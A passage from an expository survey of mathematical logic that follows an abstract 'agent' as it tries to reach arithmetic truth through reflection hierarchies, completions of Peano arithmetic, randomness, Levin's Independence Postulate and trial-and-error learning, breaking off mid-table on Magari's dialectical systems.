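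For n = 1 this is Gödel's first theorem for sound theories. Tarski's theorem follows from the other cases. If some formula defined true arithmetic, it would be a Σn formula for some n, and true arithmetic would have to lack a true Πn sentence, which is impossible because it contains every true sentence. Salehi interprets Tarski's theorem as Gödel's theorem for a stronger agent, one that lists its beliefs using answers to some definable but uncomputable problem.

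In the paper with the diagonal-free proofs, Salehi also derives the diagonal lemma from Tarski's theorem, for equivalences that are true but that PA need not prove. By Tarski's theorem, the negation of any formula F(x) does not define truth, so it gives the wrong answer on some sentence. F therefore holds of that sentence's code if and only if the sentence is true, as the lemma requires.

Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, also constructs a setting in which these theorems all fail. The language has addition but no multiplication, so a program can decide which sentences are true. The coding gives every true sentence an even number and every false one an odd number, so "x is even" defines truth in this language. With multiplication, no program could compute such a coding, because it would have to decide every sentence.

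### Asserting one's own soundness

An agent that cannot define the truth might still climb towards it. If it trusts its present beliefs T, it can add axioms that express this trust, and then do the same for the enlarged set. The simplest new axiom is Con(T). Logicians also study two stronger principles:

- *Local reflection* adds "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A.
- *Uniform reflection* adds "for every x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)" for each formula A.

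Both are infinite lists of axioms. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) explains that the single statement "every theorem of T is true" would require an extra symbol for truth. The partial definitions of truth are enough to state this for the theorems at one fixed level of the hierarchy.

If T is sound, all the new axioms are true, so an agent that starts from PA never acquires a false belief this way. Uniform reflection is stronger than local reflection, which can only confirm instances one at a time. Suppose T can prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but cannot prove "for every x, A(x)". If T can also prove that every instance has a proof, uniform reflection yields the general statement.

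Turing studied the repetition of such steps in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Let T₀ be PA, and let each T_(n+1) add to T_n the chosen principle for T_n. T_ω combines all the finite stages T₀, T₁, T₂, .... T_(ω+1) then adds the principle for T_ω, and the sequence continues in the same way. The subscripts are *ordinals*, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, ... is ω, the first after ω, ω·2, ω·3, ... is ω², and the first after ω, ω², ω³, ... is ω^ω.

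To state that T_ω is consistent, the agent needs a formula for the axioms of T_ω, which requires a program that lists the earlier stages. Stephen Kleene's system of *ordinal notations* provides such programs. A notation is a number that stands for 0, for the successor of an earlier notation, or for the limit of an increasing sequence of notations that a program lists. Each finite ordinal has only one notation, but infinitely many programs list a sequence with limit ω. The theory at the next stage depends on which program the agent uses.

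### How the notation can contain the answer

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves it, even if each step adds only a consistency statement. This does not get around Gödel's theorem, because the result depends entirely on how the notation is chosen. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the proof.

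Take Goldbach's conjecture. Let e be a program that, on input n, tests the even numbers from 4 up to n. If all of them are sums of two primes, e outputs the notation for n. If e finds a counterexample, it outputs the notation for λ + 1, where λ is the limit notation built from e itself. (A standard construction lets a program use its own code.)

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, e lists 0, 1, 2, ..., so λ is a notation for ω. If it is false, the stages below λ include λ + 1, so T_λ includes the axioms of T_(λ+1), one of which is Con(T_λ). T_λ then proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem T_λ is inconsistent. PA can prove all this, and therefore proves "if Con(T_λ), then Goldbach's conjecture". T_(λ+1) has Con(T_λ) as an axiom, so it proves the conjecture.

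The theory would also prove Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture were false, because the theory would then be inconsistent and prove everything. The agent can write down the notation without knowing whether the conjecture is true, but it must know that the conjecture is true to know that the notation is genuine and the resulting theory is safe to believe.

The argument doesn't need the infinitely many consistency axioms below λ. The same trick works on PA directly if we describe its axioms with the contrived formula "x is an axiom of PA, or x is 0 = 1 and Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample". If the conjecture is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. But the consistency statement based on this description implies the conjecture. Turing's construction has to reach ω because that is the first stage where the agent has a choice of descriptions.

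Turing hoped to reach the Π2 truths as well, using a form of local reflection, but Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this is impossible. An agent that iterates either consistency or local reflection over all genuine notations can prove exactly the sentences that follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences (Frittaion 2024, *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*).

To see why there are no others, suppose that everything T proves follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, and consider a new axiom "if T proves A, then A". If T does not prove A, then "T does not prove A" is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from it. If T does prove A, then A follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, and the axiom follows from A. So in both cases the new axiom follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. A Σ2 formula defines the consequences of PA and the true Π1 sentences, so by Salehi's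 theorem some true Π2 sentence is not among them.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Iterating uniform reflection removes this limit. Feferman proved that for every true sentence of arithmetic there is a notation along which iterated uniform reflection proves it. His notoriously intricate proof used the *recursive ω-rule*, which lets one conclude "for every x, A(x)" when a program can produce a proof of A(n) for each number n. Joseph Shoenfield had shown that PA with this rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), Feferman simulated applications of the rule by iterating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation.

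*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a simpler proof. It converts each sentence into an ordering of numbers that a program can compute. The sentence is true exactly when the ordering is a *well-order*, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence.

The twin prime conjecture is an example. For each m, run a search for a pair of twin primes above m. The ordering contains an element (m, s) whenever this search is still running after s steps. Elements with a smaller m come first, and for the same m, later steps come before earlier ones. If the conjecture is true, every search ends, so each m contributes a finite block and the ordering has the same shape as ω. If the conjecture is false, some search never ends, and for that m, (m, 0), (m, 1), (m, 2), ... is an infinite descending sequence.

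Transfinite induction along an ordering is the principle that if a property holds of an element whenever it holds of all earlier ones, then it holds of every element. Here the property of (m, s) is that the search for m ends. To prove it for (m, s), we can assume it holds of all earlier elements. If (m, s + 1) is in the ordering, it comes earlier, so the search for m ends. If (m, s + 1) is not in the ordering, the search has already ended. So every search ends, and the conjecture follows.

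The last step is to derive transfinite induction from reflection. Each element of the ordering is assigned a theory that includes uniform reflection for the theories assigned to earlier elements. If PA can prove that for every c before b, an earlier theory proves the property for c, then uniform reflection implies that the property holds for every c before b, and the induction can move on to b. Pakhomov and colleagues use Löb's theorem, a relative of the second incompleteness theorem, to carry out this argument in PA without assuming that the ordering is a well-order. Adding one element at the top of the ordering completes the proof. If there are infinitely many twin primes, ω + 1 stages of reflection along this ordering prove it.

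Sentences with more quantifiers need longer orderings. Pakhomov and colleagues combined their proof with a theorem by Christopher Ash and Julia Knight about computable orderings, and obtained these lengths:

| True sentences | Length along computable orderings | Length along Kleene's notations |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Π3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Π5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Π(2n+1) | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |

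The middle column allows any computable ordering that PA can prove to be linear. Its lengths are shorter than those for Kleene's notations because the notations carry more information, such as which elements are limits. In the first row, two stages are enough for a true Π1 sentence because PA cannot prove that the ordering has only two elements. From Π3 onwards, the middle column's lengths are optimal. For each n ≥ 1, there is a true Π(2n) sentence that uniform reflection does not prove along any such ordering of length ω^n or less. The authors suspect that the lengths for Kleene's notations are also optimal.

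Every true sentence therefore has a proof along some notation below ω^ω, and no smaller ordinal is enough for all of them. Feferman's construction needed notations up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)), according to Pakhomov and colleagues and the Stanford Encyclopedia, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives the bound as ω^(ω^ω+1).

Because these ordinals are so small, the number of reflection steps needed to prove a sentence is not a reliable measure of its difficulty. A specially made notation can make a very deep theorem provable in a few stages. Pakhomov and colleagues call Feferman's theorem a negative result for this reason. With natural systems of notation, however, the number of steps does track a theory's strength.

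The theorem also depends on classical logic. Heyting arithmetic is PA without the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence or its negation holds. Frittaion gives a new proof that iterated uniform reflection over Heyting arithmetic proves exactly what Heyting arithmetic proves with the recursive ω-rule, which leaves out some true sentences. A constructive agent still reaches a weakened form of every truth, which puts a double negation in front of each claim that something exists or that one of two alternatives holds.

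### Why the climb is not a decision procedure

Every theory in these sequences has axioms that a program can list. A sound theory of this kind always fails to prove some true Π1 sentence, so no single notation is enough, and the agent has to choose different notations for different sentences.

The agent could let a program choose the notations. If the program outputs only genuine notations, all the resulting theories are sound. But then the agent's total beliefs are sound and computably enumerable, so by Gödel's theorem they omit some truths. Any program that outputs enough notations to prove every truth must also output some that are not genuine, and at least one of the resulting theories will contain a falsehood. If the agent believes everything that any of these theories proves, its beliefs are inconsistent.

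Telling which of these orderings are well-orders is as hard as deciding arithmetic, because a program can convert any sentence into its ordering, and the sentence is true exactly when that ordering is a well-order. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define the set of well-orders among them.

The agent might instead fix one *path* through Kleene's system, with a single notation for each ordinal that has one, and follow it all the way up. Feferman proved that along some paths, uniform reflection yields every truth of arithmetic. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* reports that no such path is definable even by a Σ¹₁ formula, which puts "there is a set of numbers such that" in front of a formula of arithmetic. A Σ¹₁ formula can define the truths of arithmetic, as the sentences that belong to some set that obeys the usual rules for "not", "if ... then" and "every" and contains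 exactly the correct equations. Such a path is therefore harder to define than the truths themselves.

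## An agent that completes arithmetic without regard to truth

No finite number of new axioms completes PA without making it inconsistent, so an agent that wants to settle every sentence must make infinitely many free choices. There are as many completions of PA as there are infinite sequences of yes and no. Only one completion is true arithmetic. The others all contain falsehoods, but some are much closer to being computable than true arithmetic is.

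### Lindenbaum's construction

Adolf Lindenbaum's method for completing a theory, from the 1920s, takes the sentences one at a time. Let A₀, A₁, A₂, ... be all the sentences of arithmetic in some fixed order. For each n in turn, the agent does the following:

1. It determines whether PA, together with the sentences accepted so far, refutes Aₙ.
2. If so, it accepts the negation of Aₙ.
3. If not, it accepts Aₙ.

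Assuming that PA is consistent, no step introduces a contradiction. If the earlier beliefs refute Aₙ, they already prove its negation, so accepting the negation adds nothing. If they do not refute Aₙ, then Aₙ is consistent with them. The whole belief set is consistent because the beliefs at every stage are. The set is complete because the agent reaches every sentence, and it contains PA's theorems because consistent beliefs that include PA never refute them.

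Truth plays no part in these steps, and the outcome depends on the order of the list. If nothing earlier in the list bears on Con(PA), the agent accepts whichever of Con(PA) and its negation comes first, because PA refutes neither.

Only step 1 is beyond an ordinary program. A program can search all proofs in PA for one showing that the accepted sentences imply the negation of Aₙ, and stop if it finds one. This program halts exactly when the answer in step 1 is yes, so an agent that can look up which programs halt needs only one look-up per sentence. Any set computable from the halting problem is limit-computable, so an agent without look-ups can reach the same completion by revising its answers. Limit-computable sets are definable in arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem the completion is not true arithmetic, whatever order the agent uses.

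### No completion can be listed

Limit-computability is the lowest level of the hierarchy at which a completion of PA exists. No program can list a completion, because a complete and consistent set that a program can list is also computable.

The sentences outside the completion cannot be listed either. A complete and consistent set contains A exactly when it does not contain the negation of A. An agent with a list of the sentences outside the completion could therefore list the completion itself, by adding A whenever the negation of A appeared. So no completion is definable by a Σ1 or Π1 formula.

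Jockusch and Soare (1972) derive a stronger result, due to Dana Scott and Stanley Tennenbaum, that no completion of PA is exactly as hard as a computably enumerable set that is easier than the halting problem. In fact, if an agent can compute a completion from a computably enumerable set, it can also use that set to solve the halting problem.

To see why, suppose that a program D decides membership in a completion by looking up items in B. For any program q, let W(q) be the sentence used earlier for the inseparable sets, which PA proves if q outputs 1 and refutes if q outputs 0. Given a program p, construct a program q that ignores its input and runs p. If p halts after s steps, q runs D on W(q) for up to s steps, using only the members of B listed by step s. If D accepts W(q), q outputs 0, and if D rejects it, q outputs 1.

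An agent with access to B can find a step t by which D finishes on W(q) and the partial list agrees with B on every item that D looks up. From step t on, D gives the same answer using the partial list as it does using B. If p halted later than t, q would do the opposite of that answer, and the completion would contain a sentence that PA refutes or omit one that PA proves. So p either halts by step t or never halts, and the agent can check which by running p for t steps.

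*The Complexity of the Set of Validities of a Theory* (2025) uses Jockusch, Lerman, Soare and Solovay's extension of this result. The extension covers sets that take any finite number of rounds to list, where each round can use the results of the one before.

### Completions weaker than the halting problem

These results leave room for completions that are easier than the halting problem but not equivalent to any computably enumerable set, and such completions exist. According to *Effectively Closed Sets* (2012), Georg Kreisel and Joseph Shoenfield proved a general theorem that yields a completion strictly below the halting problem. Jockusch and Soare's *low basis theorem*, from another 1972 paper, strengthens this result by providing a completion C that is *low*, meaning that the halting problem for programs that can look up C is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

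A low set cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, programs with access to it could compute everything that programs with access to the halting problem can. Their own halting problem would then be at least as hard as the second halting problem, which is harder than the first.

The proof determines whether each program halts before it fixes the completion. Let M₀, M₁, M₂, ... be all the programs that can look up sentences in a belief set. The proof starts with every completion of PA as a candidate and takes the programs in order. If a program runs forever on at least one remaining candidate, the proof discards all the candidates on which that program halts. Otherwise it keeps them all, since the program halts on every one.

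Each of these decisions only requires knowing whether a certain program halts. Suppose that M₀ halts on every candidate. Then there is a number n such that every way of answering the first n sentences either contradicts PA or already makes M₀ halt. Otherwise, arbitrarily long lists of answers would avoid both outcomes, and by *König's lemma* (an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an infinite path) some infinite list would too. That list would be a completion on which M₀ runs forever. A program can search for n and halt if it finds it, so n exists exactly when that program halts. Later decisions work the same way, except that a list of answers is also ruled out if it makes one of the earlier programs halt when it was supposed to run forever.

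By the same lemma, at least one candidate survives every step. An agent that can solve the halting problem can repeat all the decisions and learn which programs halt when given that candidate as input. It can then work out which sentences the candidate contains, because for each sentence some program halts exactly when the candidate contains it.

From any completion C of PA, even a low one, an agent can compute a completion of every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including standard set theory if that is consistent. Downey and Miller use a general form of this property to define the class of problems at least as hard as completing PA. The agent follows Lindenbaum's steps for the other theory. When it reaches a sentence A, it looks up in C whether a search for a refutation of A succeeds before a search for a refutation of its negation. If only one of the two is refutable,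 PA proves the correct answer and C contains it. If neither is refutable, C may contain a wrong answer, but the agent can add either A or its negation and stay consistent. The agent therefore doesn't need to determine which case it is in, as it could with the halting problem.

Some completions are also weak in that each function an agent can compute from them stays below some computable function. An agent that can decide the halting problem can compute a function that outgrows every computable function, such as the longest time that any halting program of n bits takes.

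### What coin flips can do

Flipping coins does not help an agent produce a particular uncomputable sequence. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a program with coin flips outputs one specific infinite sequence with positive probability, then a program without coin flips can output it too.

Suppose that a coin-flipping program outputs the sequence X with positive probability, however small. By a theorem of measure theory, some finite run of flips raises the probability of X above one half. An ordinary program can have this run built in. For each position in X, it simulates all possible further flips until more than half of them, by probability, agree on the answer. This answer must be the one in X, since more than half of the continuations produce X.

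Coin flips therefore cannot give an agent the halting problem or true arithmetic. But PA has many completions, and the agent could get a different one each time it tried. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) gives a simple example of how this freedom can help. No ordinary program can output an uncomputable sequence, but flipping a coin forever produces one with probability 1, because there are only countably many computable sequences.

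Coin flips can even complete some theories that have no computable completion. One such theory has only the basic sentences p₀, p₁, p₂, ... and their combinations. Its axioms come from running all programs, numbered from 0, in parallel. Whenever program e has printed its first e + 8 yes-or-no answers, the theory gains an axiom stating that these answers are not all correct for the first e + 8 basic sentences. Any computable completion would give a sequence of answers that some program e prints, but the axiom for that program rules the sequence out.

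An agent can nevertheless flip a coin for each basic sentence, accepting the sentence on heads and its negation on tails. The flips conflict with the axiom for program e with probability at most 1/2^(e+8). These probabilities sum to at most 1/256 + 1/512 + ... = 1/128, so the agent obtains a consistent completion with probability above 99%. A longer waiting period before each axiom would bring this probability closer to 100%, but never to 100%, because each axiom excludes a finite pattern of flips that has some chance of occurring.

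### Why coin flips cannot complete PA

Jockusch and Soare proved that the probability of success for PA is 0. This is because PA can describe programs designed to make the agent fail.

Suppose that M is a program with coin flips, and that it tries to state the output, 0 or 1, of another program d on every input of n bits. A completion of PA provides such a table of answers. The table has to be correct wherever d produces an output, but it can contain anything where d runs forever. Now let d have access to its own code and carry out the following process for each n:

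1. It simulates M on more and more sequences of flips, until the tables that agree with all of d's outputs so far have a total probability of at least 2/2ⁿ.
2. It picks an n-bit input that has no output yet, finds which answer to that input is more probable among these tables, and assigns the opposite output. Then it returns to step 1.

On a given input, d runs this process and outputs the assigned value if there is one. Each round rules out tables with a total probability of at least 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ rounds, and d never runs out of inputs. The process must therefore eventually wait in step 1 forever, so M produces a correct table with probability below 2/2ⁿ. A completion provides correct tables for every n, so M produces a completion with probability 0.

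This argument is a version of one that Bienvenu and Porter trace to work by Leonid Levin and Frank Stephan. Bienvenu and Porter call a set of sequences *deep* if the chance of producing the first n terms of a member falls towards 0 at a computable rate as n grows, and they show that the completions of PA form a deep set.

An agent can almost match the bound by guessing only how many n-bit inputs make d produce an output. It runs d on all n-bit inputs until that many outputs have appeared, then fills in the rest of the table arbitrarily. This count has 2ⁿ + 1 possible values, so for 20-bit inputs a random guess has about a one in a million chance of giving a correct table of about a million answers.

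In 2006, Stephan proved that if an agent can compute a completion of PA from a Martin-Löf random sequence, it can also solve the halting problem from that sequence. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test of a certain kind. For each n, such a test lists finite patterns with a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, and a sequence fails if, for every n, it begins with one of the patterns listed for that n. By the theorem of de Leeuw and his co-authors, the probability that an agent can solve the halting problem from a sequence of coin flips is 0.

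Bienvenu and Porter derive Stephan's theorem from depth. If an agent computes a completion from a sequence X, then for each n, X belongs to the rare set of sequences from which the same program gets a correct table for n-bit inputs. These sets almost form a Martin-Löf test, except that a program listing the sequences with complete tables must later withdraw those whose tables turn out to be wrong. Johanna Franklin and Keng Meng Ng had proved that the only Martin-Löf random sequences that fail a test with withdrawals are those that solve the halting problem.

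### Gödel's hope and Levin's theorem

Gödel thought that mathematicians, who do not choose axioms at random, could keep finding new ones that are evident from the meaning of the basic concepts, in a way that no machine could imitate. In 1961 he wrote that his theorems did not exclude the possibility that "every clearly posed mathematical yes-or-no question is solvable in this way". In *Forbidden Information*, Levin (2013) argues against this hope with a theorem about the information that any completion must contain.

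The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. (Levin uses a version in which each program marks its own end.) A million zeros have a short program, but a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than a million bits. The *mutual information* of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Two separate strings of coin flips almost certainly have very little mutual information. If they share their first 500 flips, they have about 500 bits.

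Levin had proved that mutual information obeys conservation laws. Processing x with a fixed program cannot increase its information about y by more than a constant, and adding coin flips to x has only about a 1/2^k chance of increasing that information by k bits. Coin flips easily produce a long and complex string, but they are unlikely to produce one with much information about a target chosen beforehand, which Levin compares to a password.

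The target in the theorem is the binary expansion of a number ρ, which can be the probability that a universal computer halts when coin flips supply its program. A program can approach this number from below by running all programs and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted. The first n bits of ρ determine which programs of up to n bits halt, because once the running total reaches the number given by those bits, another halt by a program of that length would push the total above ρ. These n bits are also random, in the sense that no program much shorter than n bits can output them.

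Let u be a universal program that can simulate every program with output 0 or 1. Levin proved that any table that gives an answer for every n-bit input and agrees with u wherever u produces an output has nearly n bits of mutual information with the beginning of ρ. The bound is n − K(K(n) | n), up to a constant. The second term is the number of bits needed to describe K(n) to someone who knows n, and it grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. Every completion of PA supplies such a table for every n, so it has unlimited information about ρ.

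The proof adapts the program d. It gives each possible table Q a weight of about 1/2^K(Q), so that simple tables weigh more. The new program takes the n-bit inputs in order. On each input, it searches for an answer that would make tables with a total weight of more than 1/2ⁿ wrong, and outputs the answer if it finds one. At some input xₙ, it never finds one and runs forever. The tables that agree with all its earlier outputs then have a total weight of at most 2/2ⁿ. An agent that knows xₙ can calculate those outputs, discard all the other tables and multiply the weights of the rest by about 2ⁿ. This makes every remaining table about n bits shorter to describe with xₙ than without it. The beginning of ρ is enough to calculate xₙ, so each of these tables also shares about n bits with ρ.

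This is consistent with the existence of low completions, even though ρ solves the halting problem and a low completion does not. It is also consistent with Andrei Muchnik's observation that the only sequences an agent can compute from every completion are the computable ones. Levin explains that having information about ρ is not the same as being able to calculate it. To extract the bits of ρ from a table, an agent must also know the table's complexity, which the table does not provide and which can take about n bits to state.

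The amount of information is small compared to the number of answers. A table for 40-bit inputs has about a trillion entries but needs only about 40 bits of information about ρ. Levin also shows that growth this slow is possible, since for any given target sequence, the first N answers of some completion contain at most about 5 log N bits of information about that sequence.

### The Independence Postulate

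An agent with an oracle for the halting problem can complete PA, so Levin's theorem alone does not rule out completing it. To conclude that no one can, Levin adds an assumption about the physical world, the *Independence Postulate*. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions, such as an internet address, are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Under the postulate, I(X : Y) < k + n + c, where c is a small constant.

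The instructions count towards the limit because a search can produce a match by luck. Among 2^k sequences of coin flips, one is likely to agree with the first k bits of any target, and a k-bit address can point to it. Since ρ has a short definition, a source of answers at a fixed address could have only a limited amount of information about ρ, but a completion needs an unlimited amount. According to the postulate, mathematicians cannot produce a completion by insight or any other means, and all their publications together contain little information about which sentences of arithmetic are true.

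The conservation laws are the main evidence for the postulate. Science explains complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, and the simplest models are deterministic or random. Neither kind increases the information about a target. If some process did supply unlimited information about ρ, so would some elementary process with no further explanation. Levin admits that no argument can exclude such a process, and compares the postulate to the principle that no engine can draw power from uniform heat. Anyone who shares Gödel's hope can reject the argument here by holding that mathematical insight does not reduce to computation and chance.

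The Church–Turing thesis, that a program can carry out any effective procedure, is too weak for Levin's purpose. It concerns the production of a specific sequence, but an agent can complete PA in many ways. It also doesn't restrict finite sequences, since they are all computable. Levin's postulate covers finite sequences and rules out any source with too much information about the target. But a table for n-bit inputs exceeds the postulate's limit only when n is larger than the length of the address plus a constant, so the postulate allows an agent to be right about all short inputs.

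Levin presented an early version of this work in 2002. After he gave a talk on it, the logician Stephen Simpson asked on a mailing list whether the results amounted to two known theorems (Simpson (2003), in *ASL Annual Meeting*). The first is that random sequences can complete some theories with no computable completion, and the second is that they cannot complete PA. Simpson later pointed out that Jockusch and Soare had proved both in 1972, though he granted that Levin had refined them and found an interesting way to state their philosophical significance.

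In a reply that Davis (2003) posted for him, *message from Leonid Levin*, Levin agreed that he should have cited the earlier paper. But he noted that his results were quantitative, and that his theorem about information was not known to follow from the statement about randomised programs. Jockusch and Soare's result covers agents that use computation and coin flips, whereas Levin's applies to any completion, however an agent obtains it.

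Levin had also written that the growth of information made the task impossible "no matter what methods are allowed". Simpson objected that this could not be literally true, because the methods might include looking up answers to the halting problem. In a second message, which Davis also posted, Levin replied that he did mean it literally and would allow even the oracle at Delphi, but would doubt any claim that it had inside information about the halting problem or his password. Simpson is right about the theorem, which does not limit what an agent with an oracle for the halting problem could do. Levin's reply depends on the postulate, which implies that no such oracle exists.

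## An agent that revises its axioms by trial and error

An agent that never retracts a belief can only list its beliefs, and no program can list a completion of PA. Suppose instead that the agent accepts a sentence provisionally, keeps computing, and drops the sentence if it finds a contradiction. The beliefs it holds in the limit can then form a completion of PA, even without an oracle for the halting problem.

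### Answers that may change

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what becomes decidable if a program may change its answer. His machine takes a number and prints a finite sequence of yeses and noes, the last of which must be correct. The sets that such machines decide are the limit-computable sets, which Putnam called *trial and error predicates*. E. Mark Gold published the same idea as "limiting recursion" in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

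Both authors were also interested in learning. In a standard problem from the field they started, a learner sees the values of an unknown computable function one at a time and names a program after each value. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct program.

Revision also helps with prediction. Suppose a rule must predict the next term of any computable sequence from the terms so far, with only finitely many errors per sequence. No computable rule can do this, because it fails on the sequence in which every term is one more than the rule's prediction. McCarthy and Shapiro (1987) show in *Turing Projectability* that a rule can succeed if it may revise each prediction while it computes. The rule predicts using the first program on a fixed list that it has found to reproduce the terms so far and give a next one. If a program earlier on the list turns out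 to do this after a longer run, the rule changes its prediction.

Some sets need only a few changes of guess per sentence, such as at most two for the set of true sentences of the form "program p halts and program q never does". Putnam proved that a fixed limit on the number of changes is possible exactly for the sets that can be built from computably enumerable sets using "and", "or" and "not". To see why a limit implies that the set can be built this way, suppose that a program changes its guess at most twice. Its final answer is "yes" if it starts at "yes" and never changes, changes exactly once, to "yes", or changes twice and ends on "yes". A program can confirm that at least one change, or at least two, have happened, so each case is a combination of computably enumerable conditions.

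### The Limit Lemma

When the number of changes is finite but has no fixed limit, the *Limit Lemma* describes what an agent can reach. Goldfarb (2025), in *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models*, credits it to Joseph Shoenfield. For any set X of numbers, three conditions are equivalent:

1. X is limit-computable.
2. X is Δ2 (definable in both Σ2 and Π2 form).
3. A program that can look up which programs halt decides membership in X.

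*From 1 to 2.* A number x is in X exactly when there is a step s such that the guess about x is "yes" at every step after s. This is a Σ2 condition. Since the guess always settles, x is also in X exactly when for every step s there is a later step at which the guess is "yes". This is a Π2 condition.

*From 2 to 1.* Since X is Σ2, there is a computable test R such that x is in X exactly when some number a passes R(x, a, b) for every b. Since X is Π2, its complement is Σ2, so there is a test S that does the same for the numbers outside X. The program lists the candidates in the order 0 for R, 0 for S, 1 for R, 1 for S, and so on. At step t it sets aside every candidate that has failed its test for some b up to t, and takes the first one left. It guesses "yes" if this candidate is for R and "no" if it is for S.

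At least one candidate never fails, and every candidate that never fails is on the correct side. Only finitely many candidates come before the first of these in the line, and each of them eventually fails. Once they have all failed, the guess is correct and does not change. This is a slightly simpler form of Putnam's proof.

To get from 1 to 3, McCarthy and Shapiro use the halting problem directly. At step t, the program looks up whether a search for a later change in the guess would ever halt. If it would, the program moves on to step t + 1; otherwise, the current guess is final.

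To show that 3 implies 1, let M be a program that decides X with look-ups. At step t, an ordinary program runs M for t steps. Whenever M looks up whether some program p halts, the ordinary program runs p for t steps and answers "yes" if p has halted by then and "no" otherwise. If M produces an output, this becomes the new guess. With correct answers, M finishes after finitely many steps, so it makes finitely many look-ups. Once t exceeds the length of this run and the running times of all the halting programs that M looks up, every guess is correct.

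### Experimental logics

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, applied trial and error to whole theories, whose axioms and rules may change over time. In the version of Hájek (1977), in *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories*, an *experimental logic* is a computable relation between times and sentences, "A is accepted at time t". It has three associated terms:

- A sentence is *recurring* if the logic accepts it at infinitely many times.
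- A sentence is *stable* if the logic accepts it at all times from some point on.
- The logic is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable.

The stable sentences are the agent's limit belief set. Jeroslow instead counted the recurring sentences as the theorems of the logic. The two sets are the same in a convergent logic. The Limit Lemma implies that convergent logics produce exactly the Δ2 sets.

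Logics that do not converge can produce harder sets. Hájek states that the sets of recurring sentences are exactly the Π2 sets, and the sets of stable sentences are exactly the Σ2 sets. For example, if an agent accepts the twin prime conjecture only at steps when it finds a new pair, it accepts the conjecture infinitely often, making it recurring, exactly when the conjecture is true. The same method works for every Π2 sentence, although no program's guesses converge to the right answer on all of them. But the agent cannot tell from this record whether the conjecture is true, because after any finite time it has accepted the conjecture only finitely often.

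Jeroslow's own definition adds a justification y to the relation, which becomes "at time t, the agent accepts y as a justification of A". Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* explains that a sentence is stable only if a single justification lasts. This matters for an agent that reasons from PA and also assumes "p never halts" for every program p not yet seen to halt. At time t, the agent considers all proofs with codes up to t that use these assumptions. It discards a proof as soon as any program that the proof assumes never halts does halt.

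If A follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences, then some proof of A relies only on programs that really run forever. The agent never rejects this proof, so A is stable. If A does not follow, the agent eventually rejects each proof of A, but it may always have found a newer one by then. Even 0 = 1 recurs, because PA has short proofs that certain programs halt after running for an enormously long time. While such a program is still running, the agent combines the proof with its assumption that the program never halts, and derives 0 = 1. It retracts 0 = 1 when the program halts, but there are infinitely many such programs.

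The agent's stable beliefs are sound and include every true Π1 sentence. Jeroslow proved that a consistent and convergent logic that contains PA and is closed under deduction misses some true Π1 sentence, so no convergent logic has exactly these beliefs as its theorems. Godziszewski concludes that the undecidable sentences lie beyond human learning. He assumes that the mind is a computing device and that whatever it can come to know is limit-computable. Even under these assumptions, his conclusion applies only to the undecidable truths as a whole, because for any single sentence some program prints the right answer from the start.

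Giving up convergence does not let an agent reach any complete and consistent belief set beyond the limit-computable ones. The agent's recurring beliefs form a Π2 set, and its stable beliefs form a Σ2 set. A complete and consistent set is always in the same class of the arithmetical hierarchy as its complement, so if it is Π2 or Σ2, it is Δ2 and therefore limit-computable.

### Magari's dialectical systems

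The definition of an experimental logic does not explain how the agent should choose what to drop. Roberto Magari proposed a specific procedure in 1974, as a model of how a mathematician, or a whole community of mathematicians, develops a theory. A *dialectical system* consists of a list of proposals and a method of deduction that produces more consequences the longer it runs. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, give a compact definition. For an agent whose deductions may use the axioms of PA, each step works as follows:

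1. The agent checks whether its deductions so far have produced a contradiction from its current beliefs.
2. If not, it accepts the next proposal on the list.
3. If so, it finds the shortest opening stretch of its beliefs that has produced a contradiction. It strikes out the last proposal in that stretch and withdraws everything that came after it.

The agent then proposes the withdrawn sentences again in the same order. It also proposes again any sentence it had struck out in a later position, since the reason for striking it out may no longer hold.

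Suppose the agent's list of proposals is "91 is prime", Con(PA), not-Con(PA). Suppose also that the agent notices at once when it holds both a sentence and its negation, but finds the factorisation 91 = 7 × 13 only at step 5. In the table, × marks a proposal the agent has struck out, and a dash marks an empty position.

| Step | What the agent does | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
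| 1 | accepts the first proposal | 91 is prime | – | – |
| 2 | accepts the second | 91 is prime | Con(PA) | – |
| 3 | accepts the third | 91 is prime | Con(PA) | not-Con(PA) |
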